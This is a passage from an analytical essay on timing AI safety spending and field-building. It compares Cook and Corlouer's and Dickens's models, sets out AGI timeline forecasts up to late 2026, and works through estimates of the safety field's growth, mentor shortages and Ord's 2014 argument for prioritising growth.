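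If the problem is easy, both arguments reverse. With long timelines, protecting the early worlds is still worthwhile, because each unit adds almost 4 percentage points even now. With short timelines, the funder soon passes the middle of the curve, so further spending achieves less and there is less need to rush. Cook and Corlouer describe a similar "sweet spot". A funder that can push the probability of success into the steep region should spend at a high rate until it gets there. A funder that will stay on the flat part whatever it does this century should spend more steadily.

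None of this happens with logarithmic returns, because difficulty cancels out and there is no later steep region to save for. The three rows of the grid would be identical as long as total work stayed between the lowest and highest plausible requirements.

A funder's wealth would also matter much less. Spending ten times as much every year multiplies research by about 2 at every date, if we ignore the existing stock and set α to zero. On a logarithmic curve, this adds the same amount to the chance of success regardless of when AGI arrives, so rich and poor funders would spend the same share of their capital each year. Each tenfold increase in money would also add the same amount to the score. With the S-curve, Cook and Corlouer find that the increments grow. Going from $4 million to $40 million adds 0.013 to the score, and the next three tenfold increases add 0.048, 0.225 and 0.351.

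Extra money still adds less at higher budgets. Going from $400 million to $2 billion adds about 0.03 per $400 million, while going from $4 billion to $4.4 billion adds 0.015, because diminishing returns within each year outweigh the rising part of the S-curve.

A funder who uses this model has to judge how far along the curve the field is, and "the chance that AGI would go well if it arrived this year" is about as hard to estimate as any number in the subject. News that the problem is harder than expected could be a reason to speed up spending or to slow it down, depending on the timeline.

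### The other inputs

Cook and Corlouer varied the remaining inputs from their defaults and plotted the resulting schedules. Their text mostly describes the direction of each change, without the average rates it gives for the grid.

Across the three discount rates tried (0.5%, the default 2%, and 5%), a higher rate means faster spending now. A success in 2100 is worth 68% as much as one today at the lowest rate, 21% at the default and 2% at the highest, so the rate largely determines whether scenarios where AGI arrives late count at all. The rate should matter less to someone who expects AGI soon, because the weights for arrival in 2030 are 96%, 85% and 67%.

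With more starting capital, the funder also spends faster, both in dollars and as a share of the capital. Cook and Corlouer compared a tenth of the default budget with ten times the default. The richer funder can go straight to the steep middle of the S-curve, while the poorer one saves to reach it later. Cook and Corlouer caution that this result depends on how much research and influence already exist.

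Weaker diminishing returns raise the spending rate. In the three versions tested, doubling the research budget buys 11%, 23% or 37% more research. At 11%, a funder has good reason to spread its money over many years. The tests changed η for research and influence together, and left out the upper part of the 90% range for each.

The result for α is stranger, because setting it to either −0.5 or 0.5 leads to faster spending than the default of zero. At −0.5, research is serial: it depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve, and each further step costs more. At 0.5, research is parallel, because earlier results let more people work at once. Cook and Corlouer found the parallel result less surprising and left the serial one for later work. Changing α affects the price of research today as well as its future trend. If the stock is 100 units, the factor R^α is 10 for parallel research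 and 0.1 for serial research. The runs may therefore differ in how expensive research is from the start, which makes them hard to interpret as a test of serial against parallel work.

Substitutability affects both what the funder buys and how fast it spends. Under the default inputs, the funder has much more research than influence, after weighting for importance. If the two are very poor substitutes, the shortage of influence limits preparedness, and the funder must spend quickly to fix it. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which decays more slowly and has weaker diminishing returns. The grid's even split between research and influence therefore results from the chosen ρ and η, and is a poor guide to how a real funder should divide its budget.

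Slower growth of capital lowers the spending rate, though not to the community's actual level, and a fire alarm raises it.

### Which inputs move the schedule most

The first input is AI timelines. Moving the median from 2030 to 2050 divides the spending rate by 1.7 on an easy problem, by 3 on a medium one and by about 7 on a hard one. In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) calculated that a funder that goes from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and changes its schedule to match, improves its score by 40%. The opposite change improves it by 20%.

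Difficulty has the second-largest effect, changing the spending rate by a factor of 1.4 with a 2030 median timeline and about 3 with a 2050 median. Unlike that of timelines, its effect has no consistent direction.

Starting capital probably ranks third. It produces a "much higher rate" of spending, but that result comes from a hundredfold difference in budgets, while Cook's 90% range covers only a fifteenfold difference. Substitutability ranks close to it, mainly because it can redirect almost half the budget. Diminishing returns, the discount rate and the growth of capital each move the spending rate in a predictable direction, but the published text gives no basis for ranking them. The serial-or-parallel input is the hardest to rank because moving it in either direction raises the spending rate.

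None of the reported single changes reverses the conclusion that the community should have spent more than 3% a year in 2022. However, two inputs are enough to move the recommended rate from 5% to 35%.

### What single changes cannot show

Cook and Corlouer's grid is more informative than their other tests because it varies two things at once. It shows that harder problems call for faster spending with a 2030 median but slower spending with a 2050 median, which they would have missed if they had tested difficulty with only one of those medians. The other inputs may interact just as strongly. Testing a low and a high value of each of the 40 inputs, one at a time, takes 81 runs including the default, while testing every combination of three values for each input would take about 12 billion billion.

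Cook and Corlouer's own examples show the effect of such combinations. In one, a funder who expects AGI around 2030 should still save. This result requires a discount rate of 0.5%, high substitutability (ρ = 0.8) and a problem with only a 0.1% chance of success today but a fairly steep curve (l = 0.1). By the formula, this funder needs about 69 more units of preparedness for a 50% chance of success, hardly more than in the hard case. But a unit at the middle of the curve is worth 250 times as much as a unit today, compared with 6.5 times in the hard case, so the funder can prepare almost only for a late AGI. In the opposite example, a funder with a median AGI date of 2050 and a problem of medium difficulty should spend fast now because research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence is getting more expensive.

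Small differences between schedules are also hard to trust, because the solver does not always find the best schedule. Two runs can differ because it stopped at different local optima, even if the input being varied has little effect.

The form of the equations also matters, and varying the inputs doesn't change it. In this model, money left over after AGI arrives has no value. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens gives it logarithmic value, and a funder who plans to use its money after AGI has a reason to spend less beforehand. Cook has since guessed that capital will most likely not be useful once AGI arrives, which favours more aggressive giving.

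Cook and Corlouer also built an alternate model, in which the funder holds a single stock of things that grow, such as skills, trust and people, and converts part of it into direct work that soon loses its value. The best schedule at first converts at most about 3% of the stock a year with medians of 2040 and 2050, and 5 to 10% with a 2030 median. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the grid, because the main model counts training a researcher as spending and the alternate model counts it as saving.

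## The shape of the AI timeline distribution

Users of Cook and Corlouer's spending model enter their AI timelines as two dates with a probability for each. The program then fits a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The fitted curve depends on which two points the user enters. In October 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2072. A log-normal curve through the first two points implies about a 7% chance of AGI within three years, while one through the last two implies 12%, though both have a median of 2040. In the running example, switching from one curve to the other moves the break-even rate from one recruit per 35 person-years to one per 24.

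### Equal averages, different advice

In the running example, the timeline distribution affects m* = aM/(1 − M) only through M, the average of exp(−aT). The four distributions below all have a mean of ten years, and a stays at 0.3.

| Deadline | Chance within two years | Chance within five years | m* | One recruit per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, in 10 years | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 64 person-years |
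| 80% chance of 6.5 years, 20% chance of 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.039 | 26 person-years |
| Even chance of 3 or 17 years | 0 | 50% | 0.078 | 13 person-years |
| Exponential (same chance every year) | 18% | 39% | 0.10 | 10 person-years |

m* rises more than sixfold from the top row to the bottom. A field-builder who gains one lasting recruit per 20 person-years (m = 0.05, the guess used earlier) should continue field-building in the first two cases and switch to direct work in the last two.

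The weight exp(−aT) is 0.74 for a deadline one year away, 0.22 for five years, 0.05 for ten and 0.002 for twenty. The 3-year case accounts for almost 99% of M in the third row. In that case, little other work gets done before the deadline, and a new recruit has little time to contribute.

The second and third rows have the same mean and standard deviation, yet m* is half as high in the second, whose distribution is skewed to the right. A small chance of a very long wait accounts for most of that distribution's spread, and a long wait adds almost nothing to M. Lengthening the right tail of a forecast therefore hardly changes the advice, but widening the forecast to the left can reverse it. Suppose a forecast puts all the probability on a deadline in ten years. Moving 5% of the probability to year 100 lowers m* by about 5%, while moving it to year one raises m* by about 75%. The median stays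 at ten years in both cases.

The exponential distribution in the last row assumes that AI has a constant yearly rate of arrival, h, until it arrives. Then M = h/(h + a), and m* equals h regardless of the growth and nearsightedness rates. Someone who believes in a constant 10% a year therefore needs one recruit per ten person-years. An exponential distribution with a mean of ten years has a median of only 6.9 years. Raising the median to ten years lowers m* to 0.069, which is still more than four times the figure for an arrival date known with certainty.

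A high enough probability of a near-term deadline would reverse the advice on its own. For a field-builder with m = 0.05, direct work is better once M exceeds 1/7. A 19% chance of a deadline in one year, a 26% chance of one in two years, or a 35% chance of one in three would each be enough, even if AI otherwise never arrives.

These thresholds depend on a. If growth and nearsightedness were slower, so that a was only 0.1, a deadline in 5 years would have a weight of 0.61 and one in 20 years a weight of 0.14. Replacing a known 10-year deadline with an even chance of one in 3 or 17 years would then raise m* by less than half, instead of fivefold.

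### A donor who decides once a decade

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021) gives the full results of the donor model introduced earlier. The model represents all AI safety funders as one donor and covers two centuries in ten-year steps. In the model, the date of AGI follows a log-normal distribution.

If the median date for AGI is 2050, a figure taken from a review of surveys, the donor's spending peaks at about 3% of the capital a year. If the median is 100 years away, the donor spends nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. If it is ten years away, the donor spends 5% a year in the first decade, then 1 to 2% a year if AGI has not appeared. Moving the median from 100 years away to ten therefore raises the peak rate about fivefold. Even a donor who expects AGI within a decade ends that decade with roughly half of the capital unspent.

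Several assumptions keep these rates low. One is that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so the donor can earn a return on the capital and loses nothing by waiting unless AGI comes first. Another is the log-normal distribution, which puts little probability on the first years when its median is far away. Because it also has a long right tail, each decade without AGI lengthens the expected wait, so spending falls after the median date.

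The value of leftover money matters most. Because that value is logarithmic, with extinction at zero, the unit of money is also an assumption. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a future with one unit left is as bad as extinction. If a donor with $10 billion spends 30% of it, this reduces the value of surviving by about 1.5% when the unit is one dollar, but by about 15% when the unit is a billion dollars. The larger unit therefore gives the donor a much stronger reason to hold back.

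In the earlier version, which gave leftover money no value, the only cost of spending early was the lost investment return. With low returns and short timelines, the donor would spend a little each decade and then spend everything that remained, usually in the decade of greatest risk or shortly before it. With high returns or long timelines, the donor always kept something for later.

William Kiely, a commenter on the essay, preferred that version. He argued that if a friendly AGI secures an astronomically large future, the money left over is trivial compared with the chance of reaching that future. Dickens replied that he had no settled view of the world after AGI. He had changed the model because the link between short timelines and fast spending is a stronger result if it holds even when money has other uses. This reasoning supports the direction of the effect but gives little support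 to 3% or 5% as a target, since those figures depend on a valuation that Dickens did not claim was more accurate.

The ten-year steps are also a problem for short timelines. Dickens chose them because his optimisation software could not handle a separate decision for every year. AGI in two years and AGI in nine years fall within the same step, so the model leaves out the part of the distribution that has the greatest effect in the running example.

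When asked how the results would apply to labour, Dickens reran the program with people instead of money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it would need, that recruitment and training increased it by 20% a year, and that the median date was 2050. In the best schedule, everyone worked on field-building until 2050, and about 30% of each decade's labour went into research after that. In a second version, researchers stayed in the field, except for the 3% who left each year. The schedule was much the same until 2080, when nearly everyone went back to field-building. Dickens was not sure that he had set this version up correctly.

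### Growing capacity and then spending it

Cook and Corlouer's alternate model covers a similar choice in more detail. A funder builds up capacity and converts it into short-lived direct work, such as applying safety ideas to current AI systems or asking AI developers for favours. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. Direct work keeps about 61% of its value after one year and 37% after two. Conversion has the same diminishing returns as research spending in the main model. In the medium case, converting half of the capacity over one year would give a 25% chance of success if AGI arrived that year.

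In all nine combinations of timeline and difficulty, conversion reaches its maximum only after the single most likely arrival date, the mode of the distribution. It seems odd to make the greatest effort after the moment of greatest danger. But capacity left alone for another year grows at some rate r. After the mode, the probability density of arrival, p(t), starts to fall, and the discount for other catastrophes, d, reduces the value of later success further. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

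r > d − p′(t)/p(t),

where −p′(t)/p(t) is the rate at which the density is falling. At the mode the density is flat, so the condition is just r > d. With r at 20% or more and d at 2%, it holds easily.

The mode of a log-normal curve can be far earlier than its median. Curves fitted to Cook and Corlouer's dates, with medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050, have modes of about 2024, 2027 and 2033, so a peak after the mode may still come before the median. The density of these curves never falls by more than about 14% a year. The condition for waiting therefore still holds at every later date, so presumably the funder starts because of diminishing returns. Conversion becomes more expensive as more of it happens in one year, and further work adds little once success is likely.

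The early part of the curve affects the results just as much. A log-normal density is zero at the starting date and can stay tiny for years. Starting from 2022, the fitted curves put the chance of AGI in the first year at 4% for a 2030 median, 0.5% for a 2040 median and 0.02% for a 2050 median. A constant yearly rate with the same medians would give about 8%, 4% and 2%. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that their result is relatively sensitive to these early probabilities. They write that some weight on AGI in the next few years would "inevitably imply a higher initial spending rate", though the schedule would probably look similar after enough years.

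The low conversion rates reported earlier, at most about 3% a year with the two later medians, are therefore partly due to the type of curve. The effect is similar in the running example, where a median 28 years away gives a break-even rate of 0.008 on the log-normal curve and 0.025 with a constant yearly rate.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Forecasts of AGI often refer to different events. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Question wording can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

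The Forecasting Research Institute requires the system to outperform strong professionals, be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The forecast date is when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after a company has built one. The median forecast is 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, and 2050 among experts.

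The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones instead. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder at mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's at mid-2030. In August, Halstead gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, compared with the 80% by January 2035 mentioned earlier. He put 60% of the probability in a period of less than three and a half years and only another 20% in the five years after that. The AI Futures Project expects a long right tail like this partly because computing power and the research workforce will grow more slowly in later years.

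In a right-skewed forecast, the most likely year comes before the median, and readers often confuse the two. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

By November 2026 the group was forecasting much shorter timelines. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

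All of these forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without the AI. The forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. In August, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog put Kokotajlo's figure for the same event at 23%.

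In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks why the METR report shifted people's views so much, when AI companies had already been describing their pace of development. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks the short forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks, and he cites data on messier workplace tasks at OpenAI and Google. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

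METR would not be surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of why their model failed highly preliminary. If new evidence can overturn a forecast within three months, its published spread was probably too narrow. Some of the extra width should go to earlier dates, where it has the most effect.

### Two forecasts in the running example

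The expert panel's dates apply only if AGI comes before 2100. Multiplying their probabilities by the 80% chance of that gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. This treats the median answers as if they all came from one person. A log-normal curve with a median 31 years after 2026 fits all four points to within about one percentage point and gives an m* of 0.009.

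The panel's published figures do not show how the 20% probability before 2039 is distributed, and m* depends mostly on that. On the fitted curve, dates in the first ten years have 14% of the probability but account for almost 90% of M. Spreading the 20% evenly over the years before 2039 nearly doubles m*. Treating the curve's median date as certain would cut m* to about 0.00003, or one recruit per 34,000 person-years. That figure is absurd because no field could grow at 0.2 a year for three decades, but it shows that a median can be a poor substitute for the full distribution.

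Among the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the one for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the obvious choice because its definition is closest to the panel's. A single probability fits many curves, and the simplest assumption is a constant yearly rate. The table also includes Metaculus's October 2025 median forecast of June 2033.

| Forecast | Assumed shape | Chance within five years | m* | One recruit per |
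|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Log-normal | 4% | 0.009 | 114 person-years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Even spread before 2039 | 8% | 0.016 | 61 person-years |
| Metaculus | Certain date | 0 | 0.048 | 21 person-years |
| Metaculus | Constant yearly rate | 41% | 0.11 | 10 person-years |
| Lifland and colleagues, 35% before 2028 | Constant yearly rate | 85% | 0.38 | 2.7 person-years |
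| Lifland and colleagues, 65% before 2028 | Constant yearly rate | 99% | 0.92 | 1.1 person-years |

Under the panel's forecast, a field-builder who gains one recruit per 20 person-years does three to six times as much good as someone doing direct work. Under the AI Futures forecast, direct work is far better. With the Metaculus median, the result depends on the shape of the distribution. The two options are almost equal if AI is certain to arrive on the median date, but direct work is about twice as good if the chance of arrival is the same each year.

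The constant rate probably overstates the chance that such an advanced system arrives within the next few weeks. But suppose the chance before 2028 is only 35%, all of it falls on the last day of 2027, and the AI otherwise never arrives. Even then, m* is 0.10, so direct work is still twice as good for this field-builder.

Someone unsure which forecast to trust can average the two values of M, weighting each by how likely they think its forecast is to be right. If they read the AI Futures forecast as a 50% chance before 2028 and use the log-normal curve for the panel, direct work is better when they give the AI Futures forecast more than about an 18% chance of being right, so it can be better even for people who think that forecast is probably wrong.

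Definitions can also change the result. AI able to cause an existential catastrophe might arrive before an expert panel agrees that AGI exists. If it always arrives three years earlier, the panel's log-normal curve gives one recruit per 47 person-years instead of one per 114. The AI Futures forecasts may instead put the deadline too early, because they assume that nobody slows AI development down. A pause or new regulation would delay the deadline and lower m*.

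The example is crude at the shortest deadlines because it counts a person-year of direct work as if someone could finish it today. On the AI Futures forecast, the deadline may arrive before the year is over. A new recruit who needs a year of training would get even less done in time.

The advantage of direct work also depends on logarithmic returns. On Cook and Corlouer's S-curve, work aimed at 2027 may achieve very little if the problem is hard.

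## The growth rate of the safety field

Faster growth in the safety field can favour doing research now if recruits don't cause all of that growth. The running example has so far assumed that they cause all of it, g. On that assumption, a fast-growing field seems the best place to recruit first and do the research later, because each recruit brings in others before the deadline. But while some people join because earlier members taught, hired or persuaded them, others would have come anyway because AI is in the news or a government has opened a safety institute.

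### When the date is known

Suppose the deadline is certain to fall in ten years and the nearsightedness rate is still 0.1. By then, one recruit and everyone who joined because of them will total 1.6 people if g is 0.05, 7.4 if g is 0.2 and 55 if g is 0.4. The break-even rate, m*, falls from 0.043 to 0.016 to 0.003. To break even, a field-builder must gain one lasting recruit per 23 person-years in the slowest-growing field, but only one per 295 in the fastest.

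If recruits don't recruit anyone else, m* is 0.058, or one recruit per 17 person-years, at all three growth rates. When the date is known, outside growth reduces the value of research and of recruiting by the same proportion, so g cancels.

### Why faster growth can favour research now

The result changes if AI has a constant chance h of arriving each year. We can treat a recruit as a series of person-years and compare the value of a person-year of direct work done t years from now with the value of one done today.

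The chance that the deadline has not passed t years from now is exp(−ht). If it has not, the remaining wait will have the same distribution as it does today, because the yearly chance of the deadline arriving never changes, so nearsightedness will do as much harm as it does now. But the field will be exp(gt) times as large, so with logarithmic returns an extra unit of work will be worth exp(−gt) times as much as it is now. Multiplying the two factors gives the expected value of that unit relative to one today, exp(−(h + g)t).

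A recruit who brings in nobody supplies one person-year every year. Adding up their value over all future years gives 1/(h + g) of today's person-years. One person-year of field-building therefore matches one of direct work when

m* = h + g.

If recruits bring in others at the field's own growth rate, g, their group grows by a factor of exp(gt) in t years. This offsets the growth of the field and leaves only exp(−ht), so the sum is 1/h and m* = h, as before. If recruits bring in others at a lower rate, b, and outside events supply the rest of the growth, m* = h + g − b.

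If AI has the same chance of arriving each year, the only growth in the field that matters is growth that would happen anyway, and more of it favours direct work over recruiting. A recruit to a growing field will soon be one of many researchers, while someone who does research today is one of the few working if AI comes early.

The table gives m* for three timelines that all have a mean of ten years.

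| Deadline | Do recruits bring in others? | g = 0.05 | g = 0.2 | g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, in 10 years | Yes | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Certain, in 10 years | No | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Even chance of 3 or 17 years | Yes | 0.084 | 0.078 | 0.063 |
| Even chance of 3 or 17 years | No | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 10% chance every year | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% chance every year | No | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

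For someone who gains one lasting recruit per 20 person-years (m = 0.05), field-building beats direct work in the top row and loses to it in all the others. A different timeline shape, or a different assumption about whether recruits go on to recruit others, can reverse the advice for this person, but changing g does not reverse it in any row.

### Growth in the donor and spending models

Self-feeding growth largely explains why the labour version of Dickens's donor model put everyone on field-building until 2050, the median date for AGI. The field starts with 1% of the labour it is likely to need, and growing a hundredfold takes 25 years at 20% a year. A field that began recruiting in 2021 would therefore reach the required size in about 2046, just before the median date. Growing that much would take 48 years at 10% a year and 14 years at 40%.

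Each decade of waiting also multiplies the labour about sixfold, with no plateau, so research has to be very urgent to be worth doing early. Because Dickens changed only a few numbers, the labour version still includes a value for having a lot of labour left over after a safe AGI. This makes some sense for money but less for safety researchers, whose main job would be done, and it biases the schedule towards recruiting.

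Cook and Corlouer tested three growth paths for a funder's capital: 5% a year throughout, 10% falling to 5% over about five years, and their default of 20% falling to 8.5% over about ten years. Slower growth led to slower spending, which is surprising because a low return gives the funder less reason to save. This is probably because slow growth leaves the funder poorer, and poorer funders in this model spend a smaller share of their money. Even with slow growth, Cook and Corlouer advise spending faster than the capital grows.

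Their model also makes growth proportional to the money the funder still holds, so spending a dollar today forfeits its share of all later growth. But new donors may arrive however much the existing funders have spent. Cook estimated that the effective altruism community's money had grown by 21% a year since 2015, but without Bankman-Fried's fortune the figure would be about 7%. He and Corlouer acknowledge that their model handles new donors poorly. They added a steady inflow of new funders in preliminary experiments and doubted that it would change their recommendations much.

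### How fast the field has grown

The most detailed public count of the field, from September 2025, lists about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety research at 68 active organisations, and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy at 45 organisations. The person who compiled it searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn and its publications. The same person had put the total at about 400 in 2022, including 300 in technical work.

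An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 grows by 21% a year for staff and 24% for organisations. The overall total rose much faster, from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 three years later, or about 40% a year. Neither estimate is reliable. The fitted curve counts each organisation's present staff from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are included from 2010. This inflates the early figures and understates growth. The method gives about 50 technical researchers in 2015, while someone who was around at the time would have guessed 30 at most. Growth from 30 to 620 in ten years would be 35% a year. The comparison with 2022 overstates growth, because the later search also found organisations that the earlier one had missed.

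The count covers people at organisations that focus on AI safety. It leaves out several Chinese groups and many academics who work on the subject under another name. A researcher at a Berkeley centre listed with 10 people put the true figure at about 18, while a member of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The running example depends on the workforce's growth rate rather than its size. A count that was always half the true figure would still give the right growth rate, but an error that changed over time would distort it.

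The number of published safety papers has grown much faster than the number of staff. A project that used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025, so the number more than doubled each year on average. The conferences grew too, which explains part of the increase, but safety's share of accepted papers also rose from 0.3% to 6.1%.

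The same data give some evidence about who causes the growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come, 150 of the 954 papers checked had one. Papers with a link increased 30-fold and papers without one about 200-fold. If the growth in linked papers measures how fast the established field reproduces itself, b is about 0.49 and g about 0.67. When AI has a constant yearly chance of arrival, the difference adds 0.18 to m*, more than the 0.10 from the timeline itself in the table.

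That calculation could be wrong in either direction. Some of the linked papers come from people who would have entered the field anyway. But many academics with no link may work on safety because earlier researchers made it respectable, which is the effect Ord hoped early research would have. A keyword search for funders cannot detect that influence. The classifier also counts topics such as adversarial robustness, which also interests people outside AI safety.

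### Plateaus

No field grows exponentially forever. Ord suggested that if a movement will spend a long time at a plateau, we should think of growth as a one-off improvement. His example is an organisation that used to raise $10,000 a year and can now raise $1,000,000.

How a plateau affects the advice depends on why growth stops. Suppose the field grows at a rate of 0.2 for five years and then stays the same size. Recruiting today may increase that final size, because the recruits and the people they bring in remain as extra members. Or the field's size may be capped by a limited number of jobs or of people with the right interests. Then recruiting today only fills the places sooner, and the field is no larger after year five than it would have been otherwise.

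| Growth of the field | Deadline in 10 years | Deadline in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No plateau | One recruit per 64 person-years | One per 1,340 |
| Plateau after 5 years, which recruits raise | One per 41 | One per 168 |
| Plateau after 5 years, at a fixed ceiling | One per 12 | One per 12 |

If recruits raise the plateau, the field-builder with one recruit per 20 person-years is still well ahead. If the plateau is fixed, the advice reverses, even with a later deadline. The plateau then acts as a deadline for recruiting, so m* is 0.086, the same as if AI were certain to arrive in five years. Long timelines therefore favor recruiting only if the field will still have room for more people.

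### Mentors and training time

In 2026 the field has no shortage of people who want to join. Many fellowships that train safety researchers accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 people are likely to complete one during the year, about twice as many as in the whole 2025 count.

The field is short of people who can supervise junior researchers. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a scarcity of senior researchers, each of whom can mentor only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. MATS Research calls the result a synthesis of impressions. It also has an interest in training programmes, though a finding that the field cannot absorb its juniors does not make those programmes look good.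 *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, also reports a shortage of research managers. One reason is that people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves.

Mentoring capacity limits how fast the field can grow. If each senior researcher can train two juniors at a time, and juniors take five years to become senior, the number of senior researchers triples every five years, which is 25% growth a year, however many people apply. If training takes ten years, growth falls to about 12% a year.

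When mentors are the bottleneck, persuading one more graduate to apply adds almost nobody to the field, because that person takes a place someone else would have filled. Since m in the running example counts only extra workers, it may be close to zero for this kind of outreach. Training a new mentor, or freeing an existing one from administration, could add several workers. 80,000 Hours notes that good research managers often do not need to be great researchers, so project managers and executive coaches could fill some of these posts.

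AI may be making the shortage worse. Interviewees told MATS Research that senior engineers benefit much more from AI coding tools than juniors, who tend to accept bad code. Organisations expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with the judgement to choose research directions. Recruits would then need longer training before they were useful.

That delay matters in the running example, which assumes that recruits start working and recruiting at once. With the ten-year deadline and g at 0.2, a two-year delay raises the break-even rate from one recruit per 64 person-years to one per 41. A five-year doctorate raises it to one per 19, so the field-builder who gains one per 20 falls just short. If AI instead has a 10% chance of arriving each year, even a two-year delay raises m* from 0.10 to 0.18. The deadline may come during the training, and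 a recruit who finishes joins a larger field and has less time to add to it.

### Ord's advice, twelve years later

In 2014, Ord wanted growth, skills and strategy to come first for about a decade. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or strategy could be worth ten times as much. He wrote that an early hour of movement-building could very well produce a hundred hours of later work.

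A survey of experts at the time gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, 26 years away. For one hour of recruiting to produce a hundred hours of work by then, a movement growing at 0.2 per year must gain one lasting recruit for every nine person-years of recruiting. At 0.1, it needs almost one for every person-year. Ord's hundredfold figure is therefore optimistic unless growth is fast, but field-building could still be the better choice even if it produced far less.

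His later essay, *Broad timelines*, gives two examples of early work that succeeded. He and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined and pledged part of their income to charity. Allan Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance when Ord met him about ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show that early work can compound, but Ord chose them because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence about the average return.

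In January 2026, Toby Tremlett promoted Ord's 2014 essay again on the Effective Altruism Forum and polled readers on whether the community should have invested more in its own growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. Three people explained their answers. Mjreard leaned towards growth, arguing that the community still lacks the talent and power that big problems demand and had several times drawn resources away from projects that were growing well. But Mjreard also thought the decade had been too successful for anyone to be very confident. Ulf Graf thought it might have been worth investing in growth as the School for Moral Ambition has, leading Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre answered mostly from the view that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion.

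Three comments are very little evidence. The shortage of mentors supports Mjreard's position more strongly, because most of the senior researchers the field lacks in 2026 would have had to enter it years earlier.

Hindsight also makes growth look better than it did beforehand, because we now know that AI did not cause a catastrophe between 2014 and 2026, the years when direct work would have counted most. If the deadline turns out to be 2030, m* in 2014 was at most 0.025, or one recruit per 40 person-years, even if recruits brought in nobody. But someone in 2014 could not have known that. With a constant yearly chance of AI and a median of 2040, m* was 0.027 if recruits brought in others at the field's rate, and 0.23 if growth of 0.2 came entirely from outside. A field-builder who brought in one recruit per 20 person-years should have recruited in the first case and done research in the second.

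The poll may also separate growth from research too sharply, since research can itself attract recruits. A reader of the 2014 essay objected that a movement needs something to form around, and that interesting research attracts people who want to do it, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. In the running example, any lasting recruits that a year of research brings in are added to m*. If the deadline is certain to be ten years away and g is 0.2, the field-builder's advantage disappears once research brings in one recruit per 29 person-years, about two-thirds of the field-builder's rate.

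## The discount on early work for nearsightedness

Ord gives two reasons for building the field first, growth and nearsightedness. How much nearsightedness reduces the value of early research is one of the least studied inputs in timing models.

### Ord's argument

Ord imagined someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. Her work could be wasted if AI turns out not to be the largest risk, if her part of the problem doesn't matter, or if regulating AI research matters more than technical work. It could also be wasted if mainstream AI researchers solve her problem anyway or later tools make it far easier. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee these outcomes, but she could have avoided the gamble by waiting until she knew more.

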